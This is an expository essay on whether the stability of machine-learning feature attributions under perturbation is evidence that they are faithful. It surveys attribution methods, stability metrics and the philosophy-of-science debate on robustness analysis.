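# Stability under Perturbation as Evidence That an Explanation Is True

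## What it means for an explanation of a model to be true, and to be stable

An explanation of a machine-learning model is a short account of how the model gets from an input to an output, such as which entries in a loan application counted against the applicant or which part of an X-ray led to a diagnosis. Many methods produce explanations automatically, but researchers can seldom compare the results with a known answer. Instead, they often make a small change to the input, the model or the method's settings, compute the explanation again and see how much it has changed. An explanation that stays much the same is called *stable*, or in many papers *robust*, and researchers commonly count this in its favour. Whether they should depends on what "true" and "stable" mean, and neither word has one settled meaning.

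### Networks and attributions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) uses the common notation f(x; θ), where x is the input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and θ is the weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Between input and output, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and a classifier ends with one score for each class. Most explanations concern the input, but some concern the inside of the network, such as a circuit, which is a small set of components that supposedly produces one behaviour.

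An attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it mattered to one output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ, relative to a baseline input that represents absence. In object recognition, the baseline might be an all-black image.

In a linear model, the correct attribution is easy to work out. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the example f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with features that vary independently around an average of zero. At the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 6 and the attribution is (1, 2, 3), which is each feature's weight times its distance from its average. Setting the third feature back to zero lowers the output by 3, which confirms its attribution. Even in this model, an explanation could report either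 a feature's weight, which is the effect of raising the feature by one unit, or its contribution, which is how far the feature moves this output from the average output. If the third feature averaged 1 instead of 0, its contribution at this input would be zero, although its weight would still be 3.

In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on all the others, so no single weight describes it. The simplest way to deal with this is to use the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this method to image classifiers. It treats the network as linear near the input and scores each pixel by how steeply the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. Integrated gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues) averages the gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference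 between the feature's values at the input and the baseline. The resulting scores always add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches off parts of the input at random, records the model's outputs, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP credits each feature with the average change in output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues,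 2017) adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes a gradient map for each copy, and averages the maps, which removes much of the speckle seen in raw gradient maps.

Two of these methods can give different numbers for the same output without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a small change in x doesn't change the output. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives 1, because the move from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. A single method can also give different numbers for the same input if the baseline changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) as an example. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients splits the credit evenly between the two features.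 With the baseline (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second feature, since only that feature has changed. An attribution is therefore true or false only once someone has specified what its numbers are meant to measure.

Readers easily mistake which question an attribution answers. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for methods that satisfy completeness and a linearity condition, a positive attribution does not in general mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution does not mean that the output is insensitive to the feature. A model with one feature illustrates the first point. Suppose the output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, any complete method must give the feature an attribution of +1 at x = 1, yet raising the feature there lowers the output.

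### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Its example is a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The system would also do well on utility, the term in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) for how much an explanation helps a user towards some goal.

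The distinction matters in practice. A clinician who mistakes a highlighted patch of a scan for what the model actually used may rely on the wrong thing. In the United States, a lender that rejects an applicant must state its principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) interprets the rules as requiring reasons that reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

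*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more exactly, relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. An attribution is faithful if its scores predict, within the tolerance, how those interventions change the output. The interventions must produce states that the model's training covered. In the linear example, the attribution predicts that the output will drop by 3 when the third feature is set to zero, and it does. The definition fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong somewhere.

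Measures of faithfulness can also give conflicting results, because they can use different interventions. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common measures. *Infidelity* is the average squared difference between the output change that an attribution predicts and the actual change. *Sufficiency* tests whether the prediction survives when only the highlighted words remain, and *comprehensiveness* tests whether it fails when those words are removed. They show that any two of these measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, if a film review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word alone is enough for a positive verdict, then highlighting only "superb" scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Any study that reports that stability and faithfulness rise and fall together, or that they don't, relies on one such measure.

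### The model and the world

An explanation can also be true of something other than the model it is meant to explain. SHAP has to fill in values for the features that have not yet been added, and Chen and colleagues compare two ways of doing it. Interventional SHAP draws the missing values without regard to the known ones, while observational SHAP draws values that usually accompany the known ones. Chen and colleagues used health-survey records of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gives body mass index no credit, while observational SHAP gives it some because it is correlated with features the model uses.

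Which ranking is better depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further under the interventional ranking, so a rejected applicant needs that one. In a second experiment, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40, because the fitted model used only a few genes from correlated groups. This ranking suits a biologist, who wants to find the other genes in those groups too.

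Faithfulness concerns the model only. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which studies models that predict how students will perform, notes that removing the highly ranked features changes the predictions but does not establish that those features cause the students' results. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a method that estimates attributions from the data and the predictions alone, without ever querying the model, so it can aim only at truth about the data. The difference between truth about the model and truth about the data matters for stability because correlations in the world can be very stable. Observational attributions would keep crediting body mass index in one large sample of patients after another, and each time the credit would be false as a statement about what that model computes.

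### Why the right answer is usually missing

Anyone who has a network's weights can replay every multiplication it performs, but there is no agreed standard for which short summary of that arithmetic is correct. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this lack of a standard the ground-truth problem. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that an explanation can often be completely faithful only if it is the complete description of the model. A reader could not take in a description that large.

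Human judgement cannot establish whether an explanation is true. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which their method also credited pixels on the leaf. An evaluation based on a hand-drawn box around the butterfly would count those pixels as an error, but the network may well use the leaf. Blanking out pixels and measuring the change in the network's score is also unreliable, because the altered picture may resemble nothing in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could distinguish between a misbehaving model, a misbehaving attribution method and a side effect of altering the data, so they turned to axioms.

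SmoothGrad shows how easily plausibility can replace faithfulness as the test of an explanation. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the speckle in raw gradient maps might be faithful, because the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision. They had no known correct explanation to compare against, so they judged the smoothed maps by eye, partly on whether the highlights fell on the object. The smoothed maps looked better, which makes them more plausible but doesn't show that they are more faithful.

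In a known-answer test, researchers evaluate an explanation method on a model they built so that its correct explanation is known in advance. The result must then carry over to models not built this way. For most working systems, researchers have to rely on proxies, measurable properties that are supposed to accompany faithfulness, and stability is among the most popular.

### What can change

An explanation is stable only with respect to a particular change, or perturbation. Researchers most often perturb the input. When Smilkov and colleagues moved between two images that no person could tell apart, both of which the network classified correctly, the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply. Researchers also perturb the weights, by adding noise or retraining from a different random start, and the data sample. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* computes its rankings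 on different partitions of the data, and cautions that a stable overall ranking does not make the explanation for any one student stable.

One can also keep the model and the input fixed and change the random seed or the explanation method. LIME samples variants of the input at random, so a new seed can alter its output. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the uncertainty in its explanations is too important to overlook. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

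The meaning of instability depends on what changed. If only LIME's random seed changes, the correct explanation stays the same, so when two runs disagree, at least one is inaccurate. Two methods that disagree may be measuring different things. Changing the input or retraining the model may change the correct explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a case of retraining in which two features carry the same information, so one run may produce a model that relies more on the first feature and the next run a model that relies more on the second. If the features are fully interchangeable, no fixed ranking of the pair can match the models' own attributions more than half the time.

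### Three strengths of the claim

People who rely on stability rarely say whether they treat it as a requirement for an explanation to be true, as proof that it is true, or as evidence that it is.

*Stability as a requirement* is the claim that a true explanation must be stable. Jacovi and Goldberg call a method unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. This follows from the assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They found that other researchers' tests relied on this assumption, but did not defend it themselves. They add that it works better for disproof, since one bad pair of inputs refutes a method, while a proof would require checking a vast number of pairs. A companion assumption, for changes to the weights, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they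 reason alike. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) reject this companion assumption in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, arguing that two models can behave identically and rely on radically different mechanisms. An attribution that describes only how outputs depend on inputs should still be the same for both models, but an account of their mechanisms should differ.

*Stability as proof* is the claim that a stable explanation is true. Taken literally, this is false, because a method that gives every feature the same score, whatever the model, is perfectly stable, as *The Attribution Impossibility* notes. A serious version of the claim can therefore cover only methods whose output depends on the model. Lee and colleagues come closest to asserting such a version in a section heading, where they write that robust and reproducible explanations yield faithfulness. But they also call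 reproducibility necessary and not sufficient. In their example, every doctor in some translation data is male and every male is a doctor. If a neuron responds to these people, the data support the readings "doctor" and "male" equally well, however often one repeats the analysis.

*Stability as evidence* is the claim that stability raises the probability of truth, so that P(true | stable) > P(true), where "true" means faithful within some tolerance. This claim is weaker than either of the others, and it follows from the first if some false explanations are unstable. When every true explanation is stable, P(true | stable) equals P(true) divided by P(stable), which is larger than P(true) if P(stable) is below 1. The gain can be small. If 95 per cent of explanations are stable, a prior probability of 50 per cent rises only to about 53 per cent.

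Schuster and Boge hold a position of this kind. They want each method to give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases, which rules out the method with equal scores. They also want several such methods to agree. They grant that consistency alone does not ensure correctness, but they see no other general way to make explanations more trustworthy when the correct answer is unknown. The studies they cite show only that failing these conditions damages trust. They write that future experiments, on benchmarks where a correct explanation is known, should test how strongly meeting the conditions correlates with being correct.

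## How the stability of an explanation is measured

The model f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) outputs the larger of its two inputs. Its gradient is (1, 0) at the point (1.00, 0.99), where only the first input affects the output, and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00), where only the second does. Moving between these points changes each input by 0.01 and leaves the output at 1.00, but all the credit shifts from the first feature to the second. Measuring the size of this shift does not settle whether it counts against the gradient.

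To measure an explanation's stability, researchers have to decide which changes to the input to try, how to compare two explanations, and whether to report the largest or the average change in the explanation. The same explanation can count as stable or unstable depending on these decisions.

### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how far an explanation moves relative to the input. For an input x with explanation e(x), they searched the inputs x′ within a fixed distance ε of x for the one that gives the largest value of

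‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length. This largest value is the *local Lipschitz estimate*. In the max example, the two inputs are 0.01 × √2 apart and the two gradients are √2 apart, so the ratio for this pair is 100. A search would find a worse pair. Starting from (1.00, 0.99), the gradient already flips just past the tie at (0.995, 0.995), which is half as far away, and there the ratio is close to 200. From starting points still nearer to a tie, it grows without limit.

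Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that no value of the estimate is ideal in itself, so they use it only to compare methods. They first applied LIME and SHAP to two classifiers of the same artificial two-dimensional data, one linear and the other a two-layer neural network. Both methods gave stable explanations of the linear classifier, as accurate methods should, because a linear model has the same weights everywhere. Their explanations of the neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring points, and the two methods often disagreed. The correct explanation of the network may itself change from point to point, and the comparison cannot separate that change from errors made by LIME and SHAP.

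Their image experiments kept the prediction almost constant. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found a copy that looked the same and received almost the same probability (0.7307 against 0.7308), but had a very different gradient map. On handwritten digits, every method they tried was sensitive to small changes, and LIME was the most sensitive. For criminal-justice records, they instead took the largest ratio among pairs of real records, because the entries are categories and can't be changed by small amounts.

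A limited search can miss the worst neighbour, so each estimate is a lower bound. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per search for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower, so the true gap between LIME and the gradient methods may be larger than reported. But unless the experimenter fixes LIME's random seed, part of the difference between two explanations comes from LIME's random sampling. Dividing that part by a tiny distance between inputs can give a huge ratio, so some of LIME's apparent sensitivity to the input could be sampling noise.

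### Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the division. Their *max-sensitivity* is the largest change in the explanation over all inputs within a radius r:

max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Max-sensitivity within radius r is at most r times the largest Lipschitz ratio within that radius. Many networks, like the max function, consist of linear pieces, and their gradients jump where two pieces meet. The Lipschitz ratio can be infinite at such a jump, but max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores are bounded.

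The drawback is that the measured stability now depends on r. The point (1.00, 0.99) lies about 0.007 from the nearest tie. With r = 0.005, the max-sensitivity of the gradient there is 0, which indicates perfect stability. With r = 0.01 and the same model, input and explanation method, it is √2, or about 1.41, the largest change possible for this function's gradient.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such formulas, notes that a few isolated points can determine any measure based on a maximum. An alternative is *average sensitivity*, the mean change over inputs drawn at random from the neighbourhood. In a disc of radius 0.02 around (1.00, 0.99), about 28 per cent of the points lie beyond the tie, so the average change is about 0.40 while the maximum is 1.41. The maximum is the relevant figure when an adversary might choose the input, while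 the average is closer to what a user would see under ordinary noise.

### Comparing scores or comparing rankings

All these measures compare scores, but people usually read an attribution as a list of the features that mattered most. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, therefore counted how many of the k highest-ranked features stay in the top k, a measure known as *top-k intersection*. They also used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two explanations rank all the features in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. The *Jaccard index*, which is similar to top-k intersection, divides the number of features that two top-k lists share by the number that appear in either.

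An explanation can look stable when its scores are compared but unstable when its rankings are compared, or the reverse. Suppose that six features receive scores of 0.11, 0.11, 0.11, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and that after a small change the first three drop to 0.10 while the last three rise to 0.11. The distance between the two explanations is only about 0.02, but their top-three lists share no features. If every score doubles instead, the distance can be large even though the ranking stays the same.

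In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same trained model and the same input. In one example, a credit model confidently rejected an applicant. The main reasons in the first run were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length, while in the second they were savings, checking account status and credit history. Across several datasets, they found that SHAP could look stable when measured by the distance between scores, even though the top-ranked features changed substantially.

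Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, also reran SHAP without changing the input, and on two of their four datasets the scores were practically identical over 50 runs. The most likely reason their results differ from those of Hwang and colleagues is the background data, which SHAP uses to fill in missing features. Hwang and colleagues drew a new set of 100 background records for each run, whereas Conti and colleagues report using the same background data throughout. Rerunning the same method on the same input can therefore test different things, depending on how much of the method is allowed to vary.

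Conti and colleagues measure the reliability of a ranking with *k-stability*. They estimate the distribution of each feature's score over many runs and find the largest k for which the distributions of the top k features barely overlap. If two features are equally important, an accurate method will give them overlapping scores, and k will be low. The measure shows whether repeated runs can separate the features, which depends on the model as well as the method.

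For text, the choice of similarity measure can decide a study's conclusion. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, used LIME to explain a classifier that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms. In one description, they changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". "Heartburn" stayed at the top of the explanation, while most of the words below it moved or changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the two explanations was 0.10 by a measure that counts matching positions and 0.90 by a weighted Jaccard index that depends mostly on the top few words.

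Burger and colleagues then searched for word changes that would push the similarity below 0.5, running a separate search for each measure. On the symptom data, the search succeeded for all 50 texts when they counted matching positions, for 98 per cent with the plain Jaccard index and for 2 per cent with the weighted one. Whether LIME appears fragile therefore depends heavily on the measure, even with the same classifier and the same kind of text. They attribute the result for matching positions mainly to LIME's random sampling. They also note that the usual measures treat "vomit" and "puked" as unrelated features, and propose giving partial credit for synonyms.

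### Small displacements in images

Images raise a similar problem, because neighbouring pixels are almost interchangeable to a viewer. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) show that top-k intersection counts a highlighted pixel as lost if the highlight moves by one pixel. Their alternative accepts a pixel if it lies within w positions, in any direction, of a pixel in the other explanation's top k. They tested integrated gradients on small images of digits and clothing, using an attack designed to push the most important pixels out of the top k. Top-k intersection fell to around 40 per cent, but more than 90 per cent of the top pixels still had a match within one pixel, so much of the apparent change came from tiny shifts in position.

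However, some of this increase comes from the tolerance itself. Each digit image in this dataset has 784 pixels, and Kamath and colleagues compared the top 100. Two random sets of 100 pixels would overlap by about 13 per cent, but with a tolerance of one pixel they would score roughly 70 per cent. A score above 90 per cent is still better than chance, but much less impressive than the comparison with the original 40 per cent suggests.

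Kamath and colleagues also showed people pairs of attribution maps from before and after a change to the image, and classified about 70 per cent of the answers as agreeing with a tolerant measure. They counted several different answers as agreement, including a preference for the map of the altered image. Such a survey shows which differences people notice, but the importance of a difference depends on how the map is used. A one-pixel shift is harmless to a reader who wants to know which part of the picture mattered, though it could matter to an engineer who suspects that the network relies on individual pixels.

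Rank correlation can also overstate stability by making unrelated explanations look similar. *A Note about* (2018) compares pairs of random score lists that share some zeros, as attribution maps do when both assign zero to the same background pixels. When half of the entries are zero in both lists, the shared zeros push Spearman's correlation above 0.8, even though the remaining scores are random. The paper recommends computing the correlation only over pixels that differ from the baseline.

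### What counts as the same input

Every measure of stability under input changes also assumes that the original and altered inputs are, in some sense, the same. Most studies define sameness by numerical closeness, but a model may respond differently to inputs that are numerically close. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of at most 0.05 to the pixels of an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. When the limit was 0.06, it misclassified 85 per cent. If a stability test includes such copies, some of the change it records in the explanation comes from the change in the model's answer. Many tests exclude these copies by requiring the predicted class to stay the same, but the definition of max-sensitivity above does not.

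Even the same class does not guarantee the same computation. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, trained a small network on points arranged in circles. Some slightly altered points kept their class, but their hidden activations were close to those of the other class. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, so they divide the change in the explanation by a measure of how much the model changed. Their three versions are:

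- *relative input stability*, which divides by the percentage change in the input;
- *relative representation stability*, which divides by the percentage change in the hidden activations;
- *relative output stability*, which divides by the change in the class scores.

In each case, the numerator is the percentage change in the explanation, computed feature by feature. The final value is the largest ratio among altered inputs of the same class. If the denominator is too close to zero, a small constant replaces it. Despite the name, a high value means low stability.

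Percentages allow comparison between methods whose scores have different scales, but they break down when a score is zero. In the max example, the gradient (1, 0) has no defined percentage change in its second entry. If one keeps the plain change of √2 as the numerator and varies only the denominator, the example still shows how much the choice matters:

| What is compared | Change between the two inputs | Resulting ratio |
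|---|---|---|
| Input | about 1 per cent in each feature | about 100 |
| Output | none, so a constant of, say, 0.001 takes its place | about 1,400 |
| Hidden activations | 100 per cent in one of the two units | about 1.4 |

The last row assumes a network that computes the maximum as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), with one hidden unit for each term. Between the two inputs, the second unit falls from 0.01 to 0, and the network switches from one linear rule to another. The flip in the gradient is therefore in proportion to the change in hidden activations but far out of proportion to the change in output. The result for hidden activations depends on how the network is built. If the network computes the same maximum as x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁), the second unit starts at exactly 0 and its percentage change is undefined.

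Agarwal and colleagues compared seven explanation methods on datasets about credit, bail and income. For each dataset, they used 50 altered copies of each of 100 test cases. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output measures, by an average of 12.7 per cent, but no method was completely stable.

Kiourti and colleagues instead use the output to decide which inputs to include. An altered input counts as similar if it lies within a distance ρ of the original and its score for the predicted class differs by at most δ. Their measure, *output similarity-based robustness*, is the average change in the explanation over such inputs, so a low value means high stability. They trained a separate image generator for each original image to find these inputs.

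Kiourti and colleagues tested their measure on well-trained networks and on networks whose training they had stopped early. An older measure, based on nearby training images, ranked integrated gradients last on a network that classified small colour photographs with 83.9 per cent accuracy, but fourth on a version with 56.9 per cent accuracy. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both networks. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that it assesses the explanation method rather than the quality of the model's training. But that order is not necessarily correct, because a method's stability may depend on the model it explains. Their definition of a similar output is also loose. They show generated images whose class score differs from the original's by up to 5. If the other scores stay the same, a fall of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by about 150.

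Inputs can also be far apart numerically but equivalent to the model. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) took a network that reads digit images with pixel values from 0 to 1 and subtracted 1 from every pixel. They adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to cancel the subtraction, so that every later activation and output stayed the same. The subtraction moved each image a distance of 28, far outside the neighbourhoods that stability tests normally search. Kindermans and colleagues argue that an explanation should not change when such a shift has no effect on the model, a requirement they call *input invariance*.

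Plain gradients meet the requirement in this test because the weights are unchanged, but the common variant that multiplies the gradient by the input does not. In the one-feature model f(x) = 2x, the gradient times the input at x = 1 is 2. If we subtract 1 from the input and rewrite the model as 2x + 2 to keep its output the same, the same case has x = 0 and an attribution of 0. Integrated gradients also fails with a baseline of all zeros, but it passes with a black image, one filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. Kindermans and colleagues made the black baseline fail too by shifting the images by a checkered pattern, which then appeared in the attribution map although it had no influence on the prediction.

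With integrated gradients, however, the shift also changes what a baseline of zero means. Zero stands for black when pixel values run from 0 to 1 and for white when they run from −1 to 0, so the two maps are based on comparing the digit with different reference images. If one shifts the baseline together with the input, the difference between them stays the same and so does the attribution, even for the checkered pattern. Someone who applies the test without moving the baseline will record the method as unstable, although each map is correct for its own reference image.

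## Why agreement under variation might be a sign of truth

A stability measure records how much an explanation changes, and its formula does not refer to what the model computes. The argument that stability is evidence of faithfulness comes mainly from the philosophy of science, where it is called *robustness analysis*. Scientists often cannot check a result directly, and they tend to trust it more if they keep getting it after changing how they obtained it.

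### Results that survive a change of model

The biologist Richard Levins gave the argument its best-known form in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He wrote that a complete description of several interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore simplify, and every simplified model contains assumptions they know to be false. A model's result may follow from one of these assumptions rather than from the part of the model that is right.

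Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification. Levins, who wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", called such a result a robust theorem.

His own example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. He derived it first from a model with two distinct habitats and then from one with a continuous range of environments. Both models left out genetics and showed only which population would do best, so he added a third model with one gene in two variants, which led to the same conclusion.

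Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through a case with simpler mathematics. The Lotka–Volterra model describes a prey population V and a predator population P:

dV/dt = rV − aVP
dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b is the rate at which they turn caught prey into offspring. Over time, the predator population averages r/a and the prey population averages m/(ab). If r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, both averages are 10. A pesticide that harms both species might lower r to 0.8 and raise m to 0.7. The predators then average 8 and the prey 14, so the pesticide has increased the average number of prey.

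This result, called the Volterra principle, still holds when the model is changed. If the environment can support at most 50 prey, the pesticide still raises the prey from 10 to 14 and lowers the predators from 8 to about 5.8. The original model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever, but the model with a limit on prey does not. The pesticide's effect therefore comes from something the models share, not from the simplification that produced the endless cycles.

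Weisberg divides the procedure into four steps. The scientist finds a result that the models have in common, identifies the shared structure that produces it, interprets the mathematics as a claim about real systems, and works out the conditions under which the structure would no longer produce the result. The scientist can then say that, other things being equal, if a system has the shared structure, it will show the common result.

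For explanations of a neural network, the argument would run as follows:

1. Every explanation method depends on choices that are not part of the network, such as a random seed or a set of background records.
2. Changing one of these choices leaves the network's computation as it was.
3. If the explanation were a product of such a choice, changing the choice would probably change the explanation.
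4. An explanation that survives many such changes therefore probably reflects the network.

The argument is most convincing for random seeds, since a new seed cannot alter what the network did. A new baseline does not alter it either, but it can change what the attribution measures. Changing the input may change the computation, as when max(x₁, x₂) switches from one input to the other. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, gives a different reason to vary the input. Measurements are imprecise, so an explanation that stays the same under small changes will still hold if the recorded values are slightly off. That makes the explanation safer to use, but it does not show that it was faithful at the recorded values.

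In *Veridical Data Science* (2020), Bin Yu and Karl Kumbier apply a similar idea to data analysis in general. Their stability principle is that analysts should check whether a conclusion survives reasonable changes to the data and to their own choices, including how they cleaned the data and which algorithm they used. Analysts should also discard a model that predicts badly before interpreting it, however stable its results. This second requirement tests the model against the world. The corresponding check on an attribution would be whether it predicts the model's outputs, which infidelity measures.

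### Independent routes and shared faults

Levins's phrase refers to *independent* lies, and the argument is much weaker without that word. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes scientists using several means of determination to "triangulate" on one phenomenon. Wimsatt adds that such procedures can separate the real from the illusory only if the means are at least partly independent.

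Several independent methods are less likely to all mislead than one is, because every one of them would have to fail, whereas a single method fails if any of its steps does. Hancox-Li concludes that one should multiply the methods' chances of error, even when the methods are only partly independent. Strictly, the multiplication is valid only if the errors are fully independent. In that case, three methods that are each wrong with probability 0.3 are all wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027.

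Now suppose the methods share a fault that occurs with probability 0.2 and makes all three wrong. When it does not occur, each method errs independently with probability 0.125, so each is still wrong 30 per cent of the time. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20 per cent. Adding more methods that share the fault cannot bring that chance below 20 per cent.

A researcher who sees three methods agree wants to know how likely their shared answer is to be wrong. That also depends on how many wrong answers are available:

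| | All three wrong | Wrong, if all three agree on a yes-or-no question | Wrong, if all three agree on one feature out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2.7% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| Shared fault | 20.2% | 27.3% | 27.2% |

The last column assumes that independent errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong features, while the shared fault makes all three methods pick the same wrong one. Agreement on one feature out of ten is nearly conclusive if the errors are independent, but with the shared fault it lowers the chance of error only from 30 to about 27 per cent.

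Common explanation methods can share faults. LIME and SHAP both run the network on inputs with some features removed or replaced. If the network behaves oddly on these artificial inputs, both methods may attribute its output to the same wrong feature.

Levins described a shared fault of this sort in his own field. Two different models implied that a species with a high growth rate has a smaller average population. He did not accept this as a biological fact, because in both models a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, an effect nobody had intended. Adding outside predation can reverse the result. In a simple version with a fixed limit of 1,000 animals and a predation rate of 0.1, the population settles at 500 if the growth rate is 0.2 and at 800 if it is 0.5.

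It is hard to say in general what kind of independence matters. In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach argues that definitions based on probabilistic independence fail to capture it. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, he proposes instead that a new test is usefully different if it can rule out a rival explanation of the agreement so far. Harris argues in *Robustness Reexamined* (2025) that this account has limits when the agreement is between models, as in Levins's examples.

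Schupbach's idea fits the SHAP experiments described earlier. When scores stay almost identical over 50 runs with the same background data, a rival explanation is that the stability comes from that particular set of records. Another 50 runs with those records could not rule this out, but drawing new background records for each run, as Hwang and colleagues did, tests it.

Agreement can also protect a conclusion against a mistaken assumption. Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security, or how well a claim about the evidence holds up if an assumption behind the test turns out to be false. Suppose that integrated gradients and LIME both identify income as the main reason for a rejected loan. If the baseline for integrated gradients later proves unsuitable, the LIME result still supports that conclusion.

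### The objection that agreement is not evidence

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober attacked Levins's argument in 1993. As Weisberg sets out their reasoning, a scientist who finds that several models imply the same result either knows that at least one model is true, knows that all of them are false, or does not know whether any is true. The shared result has to be true only in the first case. But scientists turn to robustness analysis because all their models are idealised, and therefore false. Orzack and Sober also objected that Levins seemed to be confirming claims about nature by studying equations, without collecting any data.

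In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that models are seldom simply true or false. Each contains a core C, which biologists have reason to believe or want to test, and a variable part V, which they add for convenience. If C implies the result R when combined with every admissible version of V, then C alone implies R. Even when biologists haven't tried every alternative, trying a wider range gives them more reason to think that R comes from C. They use observation both to choose the core and to test its predictions.

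Weisberg accepts that Orzack and Sober's argument is valid for arbitrary collections of models. In his view, robustness analysis only identifies the conditional statement that links structure to behaviour. Support for that statement comes from earlier successes in representing such systems with the same kind of mathematics. To predict what a pesticide will do in a particular orchard, a biologist must also establish that the pest and its predators have that structure and that nothing else interferes.

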